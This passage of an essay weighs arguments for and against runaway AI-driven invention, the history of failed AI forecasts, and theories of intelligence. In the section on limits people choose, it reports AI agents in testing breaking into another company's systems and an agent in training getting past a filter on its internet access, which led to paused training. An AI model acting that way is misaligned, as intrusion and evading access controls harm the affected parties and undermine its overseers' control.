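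Under the weak-link formula, how fast invention accelerates depends on how fast the slow share of the work shrinks. If automated work takes no time and the slow share halves every year, from a half to a quarter to an eighth, the whole process becomes 2, 4 and then 8 times faster, even though bottlenecks remain. If the slow share takes forty years to halve, the pace takes forty years to double.

Both papers are therefore compatible with the same arithmetic, but they differ on how quickly machines will take over the work people still do. Jones and Tonetti can point to seventy years of data, though a chatbot compiled some of it. The past is also a poor guide if general AI arrives, because engineers would not have to automate tasks one at a time if a machine could do almost any of them. The six-year result, by contrast, comes from a simple simulation, and nobody has yet seen the economy meet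 its "fast enough" condition.

### Whether intelligence is what is missing

A weak link can also lie outside the mind doing the inventing. François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular programming library for neural networks, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a brain can't do much by itself, because most of what lets people solve problems is outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not last a week. People with exceptionally high IQs don't usually make exceptional discoveries, either. On this view, civilisation as a whole improves technology, and making one of its members cleverer won't speed up progress much.

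Chollet also thought science was already a self-improving system, since it produces the instruments and computers that scientists use. It has far more people and better tools than a century ago, but he thought its progress had been roughly steady, because each field becomes harder to master and coordinating more researchers takes more effort.

This is a good argument against the idea that a lone machine could think its way to superintelligence in a sealed room. It is weaker against millions of machine researchers at a company, because they could start from nearly everything people have written and build their own institutions. Chimpanzees are also a problem for the argument, because they have lived on the same planet as people for as long as people have existed and have not built a civilisation to make up for what their brains lack. The environment matters, but intelligence evidently determines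 how much anyone can get out of it.

An intelligence explosion requires machine intelligence to keep growing rapidly until it far exceeds that of people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. Falling research productivity, bottlenecks, and shortages of energy or materials could each slow the growth well before then, and several acting together could be decisive even if none is alone.

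Thorstad adds that more computing power may not bring proportionately more intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, a machine that keeps doubling its own computing power will gain about the same amount of ability with each doubling.

This depends heavily on the scale, as Chalmers's proportionality thesis did. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points therefore has odds of about ten to one against its former self, and one that gains 800 has odds of about a hundred to one. The odds rise exponentially as the rating rises linearly. Thorstad's evidence shows that each step takes much more computing, but not that the steps are small, because that depends on whether we care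 about rating points or the odds of winning. His demand for better evidence is harder to answer, given how little Chalmers had to support the proportionality thesis.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and expect its effects to unfold over decades. They treat the invention of better AI methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate processes, each with its own pace. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers to make use of electricity.

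AI might face similar delays, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it will face longer ones wherever mistakes are dangerous. Much useful knowledge is also unwritten, and an organisation can acquire it only by doing the work. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to come into use the way earlier technologies such as electricity did. They don't claim that it is unimportant or that its abilities will stop improving.

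Their account is most convincing as an objection to the last of the four premises, that faster AI progress leads to faster invention in general. It applies less to self-sustaining acceleration inside AI research, because an AI company can use a new research agent on its own software the day the agent finishes training, without having to persuade a cautious hospital to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if AI itself improved unusually fast.

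### Nordhaus's tests

Economic statistics might show signs of an approaching runaway. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus built a growth model in which information technology leads to a singularity and compared its predictions with data. Whether growth explodes in the model depends mainly on how well information can substitute for ordinary inputs such as labour.

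*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation. The amount of labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because this is above one, abundant computing can stand in for scarce people. The owners of capital slowly collect a larger share of income, and growth accelerates. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is for substitution between tasks, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but theirs is below the critical value of one.

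The model predicts how six economic measures should move as a singularity approaches. For example, productivity should grow faster and faster, and capital's share of income should rise towards 100 per cent. Four of the six were moving in the wrong direction, including productivity growth, which was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Nordhaus concluded there would be no singularity before 2100.

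The tests were sensible, and they are evidence against the view that ordinary computers were already carrying the economy towards a singularity. They are much weaker evidence about general AI. In Nordhaus's model, the rate of innovation never changes, and growth accelerates only because capital gradually replaces labour. Good's argument is that innovation itself would speed up. That could begin in a few companies too small to affect national statistics, and it need not begin until machines can do research. Nordhaus published the final version of the paper in 2021, before any AI system could do much research.

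### Limits that people choose

Permission can also be a weak link. Machine researchers need data centres, and local residents can refuse to have them. In October 2025, Microsoft dropped its plans for one in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, though it said it would look for another site in the area. Such refusals raise costs and move projects, but they have not stopped the building boom. *Tom's Hardware* reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77 per cent more than the year before, much of it on computing.

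AI companies have slowed development more directly by pausing their own training. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

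OpenAI soon stopped again after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October.

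Chalmers guessed in 2010 that unwillingness would be the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. These pauses show that companies will sometimes stop, but not that a pause would last. A break in training delays the feedback loop without weakening it, and a company that stops alone may lose its lead. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

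In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI. That day, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with him that covers internal controls and outside auditors.

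## The case that general artificial intelligence is far off

The arguments for runaway and for bounded acceleration both assume a machine that can do research. Many people doubt that anyone will build one soon. Their first argument is that people have been predicting that such a machine was close for nearly seventy years.

### The record of forecasts

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". (The forecast is often dated 1965, when he reprinted it in a book.) Muehlhauser (2016) points out that the passage is milder in context, because Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in work on rough ground or face to face. Simon still thought machines would be technically able to do the work, and in 1980 they were nowhere near it.

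In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved his estimate for the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared such claims with what the programs could do. He found that dramatic early success gave way to unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. A chess program that Simon and two colleagues announced in 1958 lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Translation researchers solved many problems in their first year, but these were the easy ones, and the researchers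 wrongly assumed that the few left over would be similar.

Dreyfus thought the programs lacked three human abilities. The first, which he called fringe consciousness, lets a chess player sense which part of the board deserves attention without checking every move. The second is the ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental. The third is the ability to understand an ambiguous sentence from the situation without first ruling out all its other meanings. He concluded that progress on tasks that need these abilities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only prototype was the brain.

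AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or made fun of him. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, attributed to him the argument that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers until he read Dreyfus's report, which he now considers largely correct about the methods of the 1960s. Dreyfus's conclusion about digital computers has held up less well, since language models run on them and cope with ambiguous sentences. But he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of his day, so he was less wrong than he sounds.

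Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, gave a more damaging verdict after Britain's Science Research Council asked him to survey the field as an outsider. In *Artificial Intelligence*, which the council published in 1973, Lighthill (1972) blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion", the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, a program that looks two moves ahead has 900 sequences to consider, and one that looks ten moves ahead has about 590 trillion. Because each extra move multiplies the number of sequences by 30, a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further ahead.

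Lighthill found that programs worked when their programmers had given them a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject, and that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". Scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and machines smarter than people by 2000. He preferred the view that nobody would build a highly general system in the twentieth century, and he was right. The British government then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities.

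### What the failures have in common

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

The forecasts of human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala studied often differed by fifty years. But more than a third placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made, and the 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. They found it false, since only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

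Their most quotable finding, that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable forecasts, came from a spreadsheet error. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, and as they accept, the column they read as "this person is an expert" actually recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority. Good and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then recounted the forecasts by the forecaster's occupation:

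| Forecaster | Expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build general AI are the most optimistic of the groups. They might know something the others don't, but optimists are also more likely to choose that career. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this selection could make typical forecasts up to about two decades too early. The collection of forecasts is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in a version of it came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews.

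Early experts who didn't publish forecasts were more cautious. Muehlhauser reports that in a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. In 2015, Grace noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. The 50 years ended in 2022, so now only the answers of the 42 per cent have not proved wrong.

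Armstrong and Sotala explain why it is so hard to predict when general AI will arrive. People are fairly good at predicting grind, such as how long a large engineering project will take. They are bad at predicting insight, which is why mathematicians rarely say when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. Forecasters who expect general AI once computers match the brain's processing power assume that only grind is left, and they seldom argue for that assumption. But if an insight is missing, nobody can say that it is fifty years away either.

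### Narrow success and general ability

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the same mistakes keep causing the failures. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) begins with what Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating any success on a particular task as a step towards general intelligence. People described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 as such steps. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

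A related mistake is to judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for a person. Most people find chess harder than walking down a crowded pavement, but the walking has proved much harder to automate. Our abilities to see and move evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and we use them so well that we don't notice how complicated they are. A forecaster who sees a machine beat a grandmaster will therefore tend to assume that machines can already do what people find easy.

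Mitchell also objects to the names researchers give their tests. If a model beats people on a "reading comprehension" benchmark, newspapers will report that computers read better than people. But the model may only have found a shortcut, such as a pattern of words that tends to accompany the right answer, in which case it will fail on texts without that pattern. Finally, she disputes the assumption that intelligence is entirely in the brain and could exist without a body.

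Mitchell's paper explains well why people are overconfident, but its comparison with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is a weaker argument than it looks. Climbing fails because reaching the moon requires an entirely different method. Whether general AI also requires a different method is the point in dispute, and Mitchell herself wrote that researchers had not settled whether larger networks and more data would be enough. Today's systems are also broader than her examples. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas one language model can translate a contract, write a program and explain a proof. A sceptic now has to say what a system with that range lacks.

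### The abilities that today's sceptics find missing

The ability most often cited as missing from current AI is learning on the job. A new accountant finds out in her first month that one client always sends the wrong receipts, and by her second year she allows for it without thinking. A language model would need a note about the client at the start of every job. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's work on self-driving, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that general AI was still about a decade away, and gave this as one of his main reasons. He also thought that the agents of the time were not intelligent enough and were poor at using a computer.

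Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), had made a more basic objection on the same podcast a month earlier. He argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen when it acts. Because the animal has goals, it can learn from the results of its actions that it was wrong, and it keeps learning throughout its life. Sutton therefore expects general AI to come from systems that learn continually from their own experience.

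His point about goals is less convincing than it would have been a few years ago, because AI companies now also train their models by trial and error on mathematics and programming. But that training stops before customers get the model, so his point about continual learning still holds.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, stresses how few examples people need to learn. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He answered that the teenager already has a model of how the physical world behaves and can predict, without having to try it, that a car will leave the road. He thinks text can't supply such a model. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model.

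This comparison can't be the whole explanation, because children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of those bytes and still grow up to be generally intelligent. They do have a body and a world that responds when they act on it, so their case fits Sutton's argument better than an argument about the quantity of data.

The psychologist Gary Marcus sees reliability as the main problem. He has argued for years that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on cases that don't, and that researchers will have to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. Small error rates compound over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, that figure rises to 90 per cent. This arithmetic assumes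 that the system never notices its mistakes, which is too pessimistic for programming, where it can run the code and see whether it works, but about right for a legal brief that nobody checks.

Karpathy drew a similar lesson from self-driving cars. He said that going from 90 per cent reliability to 99 takes about as much work as reaching 90 did, and that each further nine takes about as much again. An impressive demonstration can therefore come many years before a product that people can trust.

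Judgement about which problems matter is the hardest of these abilities to test. Lighthill raised the issue in 1972, when he wrote that problem solving without human feelings and relationships is no good because "there is no way of seeing which are the right problems". Karpathy met a version of it when he wrote a small chatbot program called nanochat. He found coding agents of little use because they kept steering him back towards the usual way of writing such programs. This was more serious than an ordinary bug because research consists largely of doing what nobody has done before.

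Karpathy has since changed his mind about the agents, at least for everyday programming. In January 2026, only three months after the interview, he wrote on X that within a few weeks he had gone from writing about 80 per cent of his code himself to leaving about 80 per cent of it to agents. He did not give a new date for general AI.

LeCun and Marcus have not changed their positions. *Alliancy* reported in September 2026 that LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has left Meta to start a company that builds an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in this view, just as companies that sell language models have an interest in the opposite view. *Expansión* reported the same month that Marcus disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, is a general AI.

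### Sceptics' forecasts fail too

Lighthill was right about general intelligence, but he misjudged several narrower tasks. He thought that machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted, and that the prospects for commercially useful translation were poor. A cheap phone can now do all three. Mitchell listed self-driving cars, conversational companions and housekeeping robots as technologies that had proved harder than expected. ChatGPT appeared the year after her paper, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though housekeeping robots are much further behind.

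People who expect progress to level off also have trouble predicting dates and numbers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of Theodore Modis, a critic of singularity forecasts who thinks that most growth follows an S-shaped curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. In the United States it is now around 92 per cent and still rising.

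Sceptics can answer that machines managed these things without general intelligence, so the tasks were poor tests of it. That is fair for chess, but a sceptic who says it after every success will never have to concede anything. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's joke about this: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Sceptics can avoid the problem by naming the missing ability in advance and saying what would count as having it. "Real understanding" is too vague for that, but Karpathy's complaint about learning on the job works quite well, since an employer could check whether a system is better at its work after six months without anyone retraining it.

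The failed forecasts of general AI are weaker evidence that it is far off than people usually think. Every forecast that powered flight would arrive before 1903 was wrong, but those failures did not show that it was still far off. We should expect many premature predictions of any invention that people want badly and can imagine easily. The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident of a date. Armstrong and Sotala conclude, roughly, that forecasts of AI need much more uncertainty, and this applies equally to someone who is sure that nothing will happen before 2060.

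Fisher and Severini distinguish sceptics who forecast slower progress from those who, like the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that long-range forecasts of technology aren't worth much. Boden's position is reasonable, but it doesn't support the claim that general AI is far off, because that claim is itself a long-range forecast.

### What a delay would change

The forecasts that count as sceptical have also become much shorter. In 1972 the largest group of experts thought that human-level AI was more than fifty years away. Karpathy, whom people now quote as a sceptic, said ten years. If he is right, runaway invention becomes an urgent question in the mid-2030s, within the working lives of most people now arguing about it. A delay gives governments and companies longer to prepare, but it doesn't change the argument about what happens once general AI arrives.

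The delay might not postpone the start of the acceleration, because AI research doesn't need every ability on the sceptics' list. A machine that improves software doesn't need a body. It has plenty of examples to learn from, and it can often find out within minutes whether a change has worked. Learning on the job and choosing good problems matter more, and people can supply both for now. Relying on people would limit the pace, but research would still speed up if a group could get through its experiments three times as fast.

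LeCun and Sutton could reply that this only speeds up work on the wrong kind of system, but a machine programmer can write code for LeCun's world models or Sutton's trial-and-error learners as easily as for another chatbot. A sceptic who still expects a long delay has to believe that general intelligence requires an idea that many more experiments would not uncover, perhaps because nobody can find it without first understanding what intelligence is.

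## Whether general intelligence can be built without a theory of it

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, believes that the missing idea is philosophical. He argued this in *Creative Blocks*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries a shorter version. He wrote that after six decades of work on general AI, nobody was "any better at programming an AGI than Turing himself would have been".

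### Deutsch's objection

Like Chalmers, Deutsch has no doubt that general AI is possible, since a computer could in principle simulate a brain. But he thinks people lack a theory of how a mind creates new explanations, and that without one, programmers don't know what to program.

A programmer can specify the right answers in advance for a program that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, but not for one that has to explain dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity helps to hold galaxies together. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the part of Deutsch's essay where he imagines giving the programmers a list of acceptable explanations. Anyone who could write that list would already have explained dark matter. So the programmers have to know how a mind arrives at explanations, because they can't define the program by its answers.

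One participant objects that people can recognise a good explanation without already having it, so a program could generate hypotheses at random and check what each one implies against the data. Another replies that there are far too many hypotheses for this to work, and that saying "creativity is just search" is about as helpful as saying "dark matter is just physics".

Deutsch's argument is weak where a program can check the answers, but fairly strong elsewhere. Some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. A fairly simple program can check every step of a mathematical proof, for example, and could do the same for proofs that nobody has found yet. Explanations are harder to check, because many hypotheses fit the same data and nobody has written a program that reliably tells a good explanation from a contrived one.

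In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies the same reasoning to training. Programmers have improved chess programs since Turing's first design of 1948 by confining the search ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A general AI would need the freedom to decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position, or to invent a different game. Deutsch concludes that developers of general AI will have to give up setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which is how companies produce today's language models. In Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he says that these models are very useful and that he writes perhaps twice as fast with them, but he thinks their direction is "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to general AI.

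In the same interview, he says that the sign of approaching general AI would be a theory in a book or paper, not a machine. But he has also accepted a test for a machine. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Sam Altman asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. If a model passed this test before anyone had published the theory, his claim that the theory has to come first would be false, so he has taken more of a risk than sceptics who redefine AI after every success.

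Deutsch also doubts that general AI would cause runaway invention. He thinks people could already create explanations hundreds of thousands of years ago, but their technology hardly changed for nearly all the time since. Kremer blamed the slow start on small populations. Deutsch thinks population has never been the biggest factor, and gives the example of ancient Athens compared with the rest of the world. He argues that creativity evolved because it helped people copy complicated behaviour from one another, and that early societies then suppressed almost every new idea. If he is right, runaway invention needs more than minds that can invent. But AI companies would run their machines to get new ideas, so early societies may be a poor guide to what those machines would do.

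His argument about copying is weaker. He says in the interview that people are valuable because they differ, so a billion copies of one person would only compete for the same job. But an employer could give each copy a different problem, and after a year of work the copies would no longer be identical.

### What negative results leave open

A *positive theory of intelligence* would explain what intelligence is well enough for engineers to work out how to build it and how well a given design would perform. Aircraft designers have something like this for wings, since they can calculate a wing's lift from its shape before anyone builds it. Nobody can use the plans for an untrained AI system to calculate what research it will be able to do.

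People sometimes offer theorems about what learning can't do in place of such a theory. The best known is the no-free-lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. Under this theorem, every learning method does equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program has seen ten zeros in a row and must guess whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If the sequence that continues with 0 and the one that continues with 1 count equally, guessing 0 is no better than guessing 1.

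In the real world they don't count equally. Winters follow autumns, and dropped cups fall. The theorem shows that a learner has to make assumptions about its world, but not which ones to make.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that learning human-like AI from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and draw on examples of what people do in various situations. She only has to find a program that behaves as a person might, somewhat more reliably than chance. They argue that the time she needs grows so quickly with the complexity of the situations that no computer could ever finish. A fast method would also solve a family of problems that nearly all computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

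Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He found that the proof assumes, without justification, that the examples can follow almost any pattern. Human behaviour follows particular patterns, and a particular learning system may suit them. A burglar who can't quickly open every possible combination lock may still open one whose owner used her birthday. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in leanings of actual learning systems. Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands, but it doesn't show that learning general intelligence from data is feasible, which remains an open question.

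### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt to say what intelligence is came from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
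- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

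One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter put every other game, puzzle or job into the same form.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) sets each environment's weight. Every extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts. When an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the more complicated formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

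*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. But some preference among environments is hard to avoid, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many of them.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described earlier. It considers every environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

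#### Why nobody can calculate it

To find K for an environment, someone would have to find a program that describes it and show that no shorter program does. That means running all the shorter programs, and some of those never stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will run forever, so one that has produced nothing for a year might still produce the right answer tomorrow. Without K, the exact weights can't be computed, so AIXI is impossible to build.

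People can still approximate the score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested several agents on randomly generated programs. They had to choose a programming language for the test, and this choice raises a deeper problem than the lack of computing power.

#### Why the reference machine matters

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the language it is written in, or what Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*. A task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. They point out that switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a translation program. This difference hardly matters when estimating how far a billion-bit file will compress, but universal intelligence uses K as an exponent when weighting environments. If the translation program is 100 bits long, an environment's weight can change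 by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much damage a bad choice of reference machine can do. For any fixed behaviour, such as always turning left, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives enormous weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent turns left but gives no further reward once it turns right. On that machine, AIXI keeps turning left as long as the rewards for doing so are tolerably high, so it never discovers that turning right would not have ended them. With a suitable machine, any policy that a computer can follow, however stupid, comes close to the maximum score, while an AIXI designed for a different machine can come close to the minimum.

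Nobody has found a principle that separates natural machines from contrived ones like these, though most people would reject these immediately. Leike and Hutter call their results "entirely negative" and conclude that intelligence in this sense is entirely subjective. Hutter co-wrote both papers, which makes the concession more telling. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats the choice of machine as unresolved and notes that a bad choice may keep AIXI from ever settling on the best behaviour.

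Even with a perfect reference machine, engineers would know only what an agent with unlimited computing power should do. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by universal AI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads. Real agents need some initial knowledge and have limited computing power, and the formula doesn't address either.

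### Learning quickly, and ten abilities

François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he points out that a developer can bring a system to any level of skill by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. If one student passes a Spanish exam after a month of lessons and another gets the same mark after three years, most people would say the faster one has more talent for languages. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones.

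To test this, he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that small children have, such as how to count and recognise objects.

Chollet's definition accounts for how quickly a system learns, which universal intelligence misses, and it fits the sceptics' complaint that AI needs far more examples than people do. But it requires measuring prior knowledge. People bring to the puzzles whatever evolution built into the brain and years of looking at things, while a language model has already processed much of the internet. Nobody knows how to measure both on one scale. The formal version of the definition also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.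 Even with an exact measure of how quickly systems learn, we still wouldn't know how to build one that learns quickly.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, offers the most practical of the candidate definitions. It defines general AI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. An AI is scored on ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence tests, each worth 10 per cent of the total, including mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory and the storage of long-term memories. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored just under 60 per cent in total but zero for storing long-term memories.

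GPT-5's zero for long-term storage is more informative than its total of nearly 60 per cent. An accountant who forgot each client overnight would be less than 60 per cent as useful as one who remembered them. If long-term storage counted for half of the score, GPT-5's total would fall to about 32 per cent, and psychology offers no reason to prefer either weighting.

The list may also be incomplete. Psychologists developed it by studying how people differ, and a test that everyone passes reveals no differences. The list could easily omit an ability that all healthy adults share, such as choosing what to do next without instructions, even though a machine might lack it.

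### What deep-learning theory can predict

A theory of existing AI systems might be easier to find than a theory of intelligence in general. Nearly all leading systems are built with deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and theorists can now predict some of what happens during that training.

One useful result helps engineers set a network's learning rate, the size of the adjustments it makes after each batch of examples. A bad setting can ruin a training run that costs millions of dollars. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed how to scale a network so that the best setting for a small version is close to the best for a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion.

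*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Tony Bonnaire and colleagues, 2025) reports that an image generator starts to make good new images at one point in training and starts to reproduce its training images at a later one. With ten times as many training images, the later point comes about ten times later, while the earlier one stays where it is. Developers can therefore estimate how long they can train a generator before it starts to reproduce those images. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers a reason why wider language models make fewer errors. A network has to store more concepts than it can keep separate, so the concepts overlap and interfere. In the paper's model, doubling the width roughly halves the interference.

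These are scientific predictions that experiments could have refuted, but they concern errors, settings and training times. An engineer could not use them to work out whether a network twice as wide could plan an experiment that a good biologist would think worth running.

### Building first and understanding later

Deutsch's critics can accept all of this and deny that it matters. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824. Newcomen could draw on earlier demonstrations that air pressure could push a piston, but neither he nor the engineers who improved his engine over the next hundred years had a theory of heat.

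Carnot's theory set a limit on the efficiency of heat engines. In modern terms, an engine working between 150°C and 40°C can turn at most 26 per cent of its heat into work, whatever its design. Engineers without the theory could improve an engine but could not know how much improvement was left. AI researchers are in that position now, which is why Davidson and colleagues could only guess how far software might improve.

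Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of it. Deutsch accepts that this is the only known case of thought arising. He says that repeating the process inside a computer would be the most immoral experiment in history, because it would cause vast suffering. This moral objection doesn't show that the experiment would fail.

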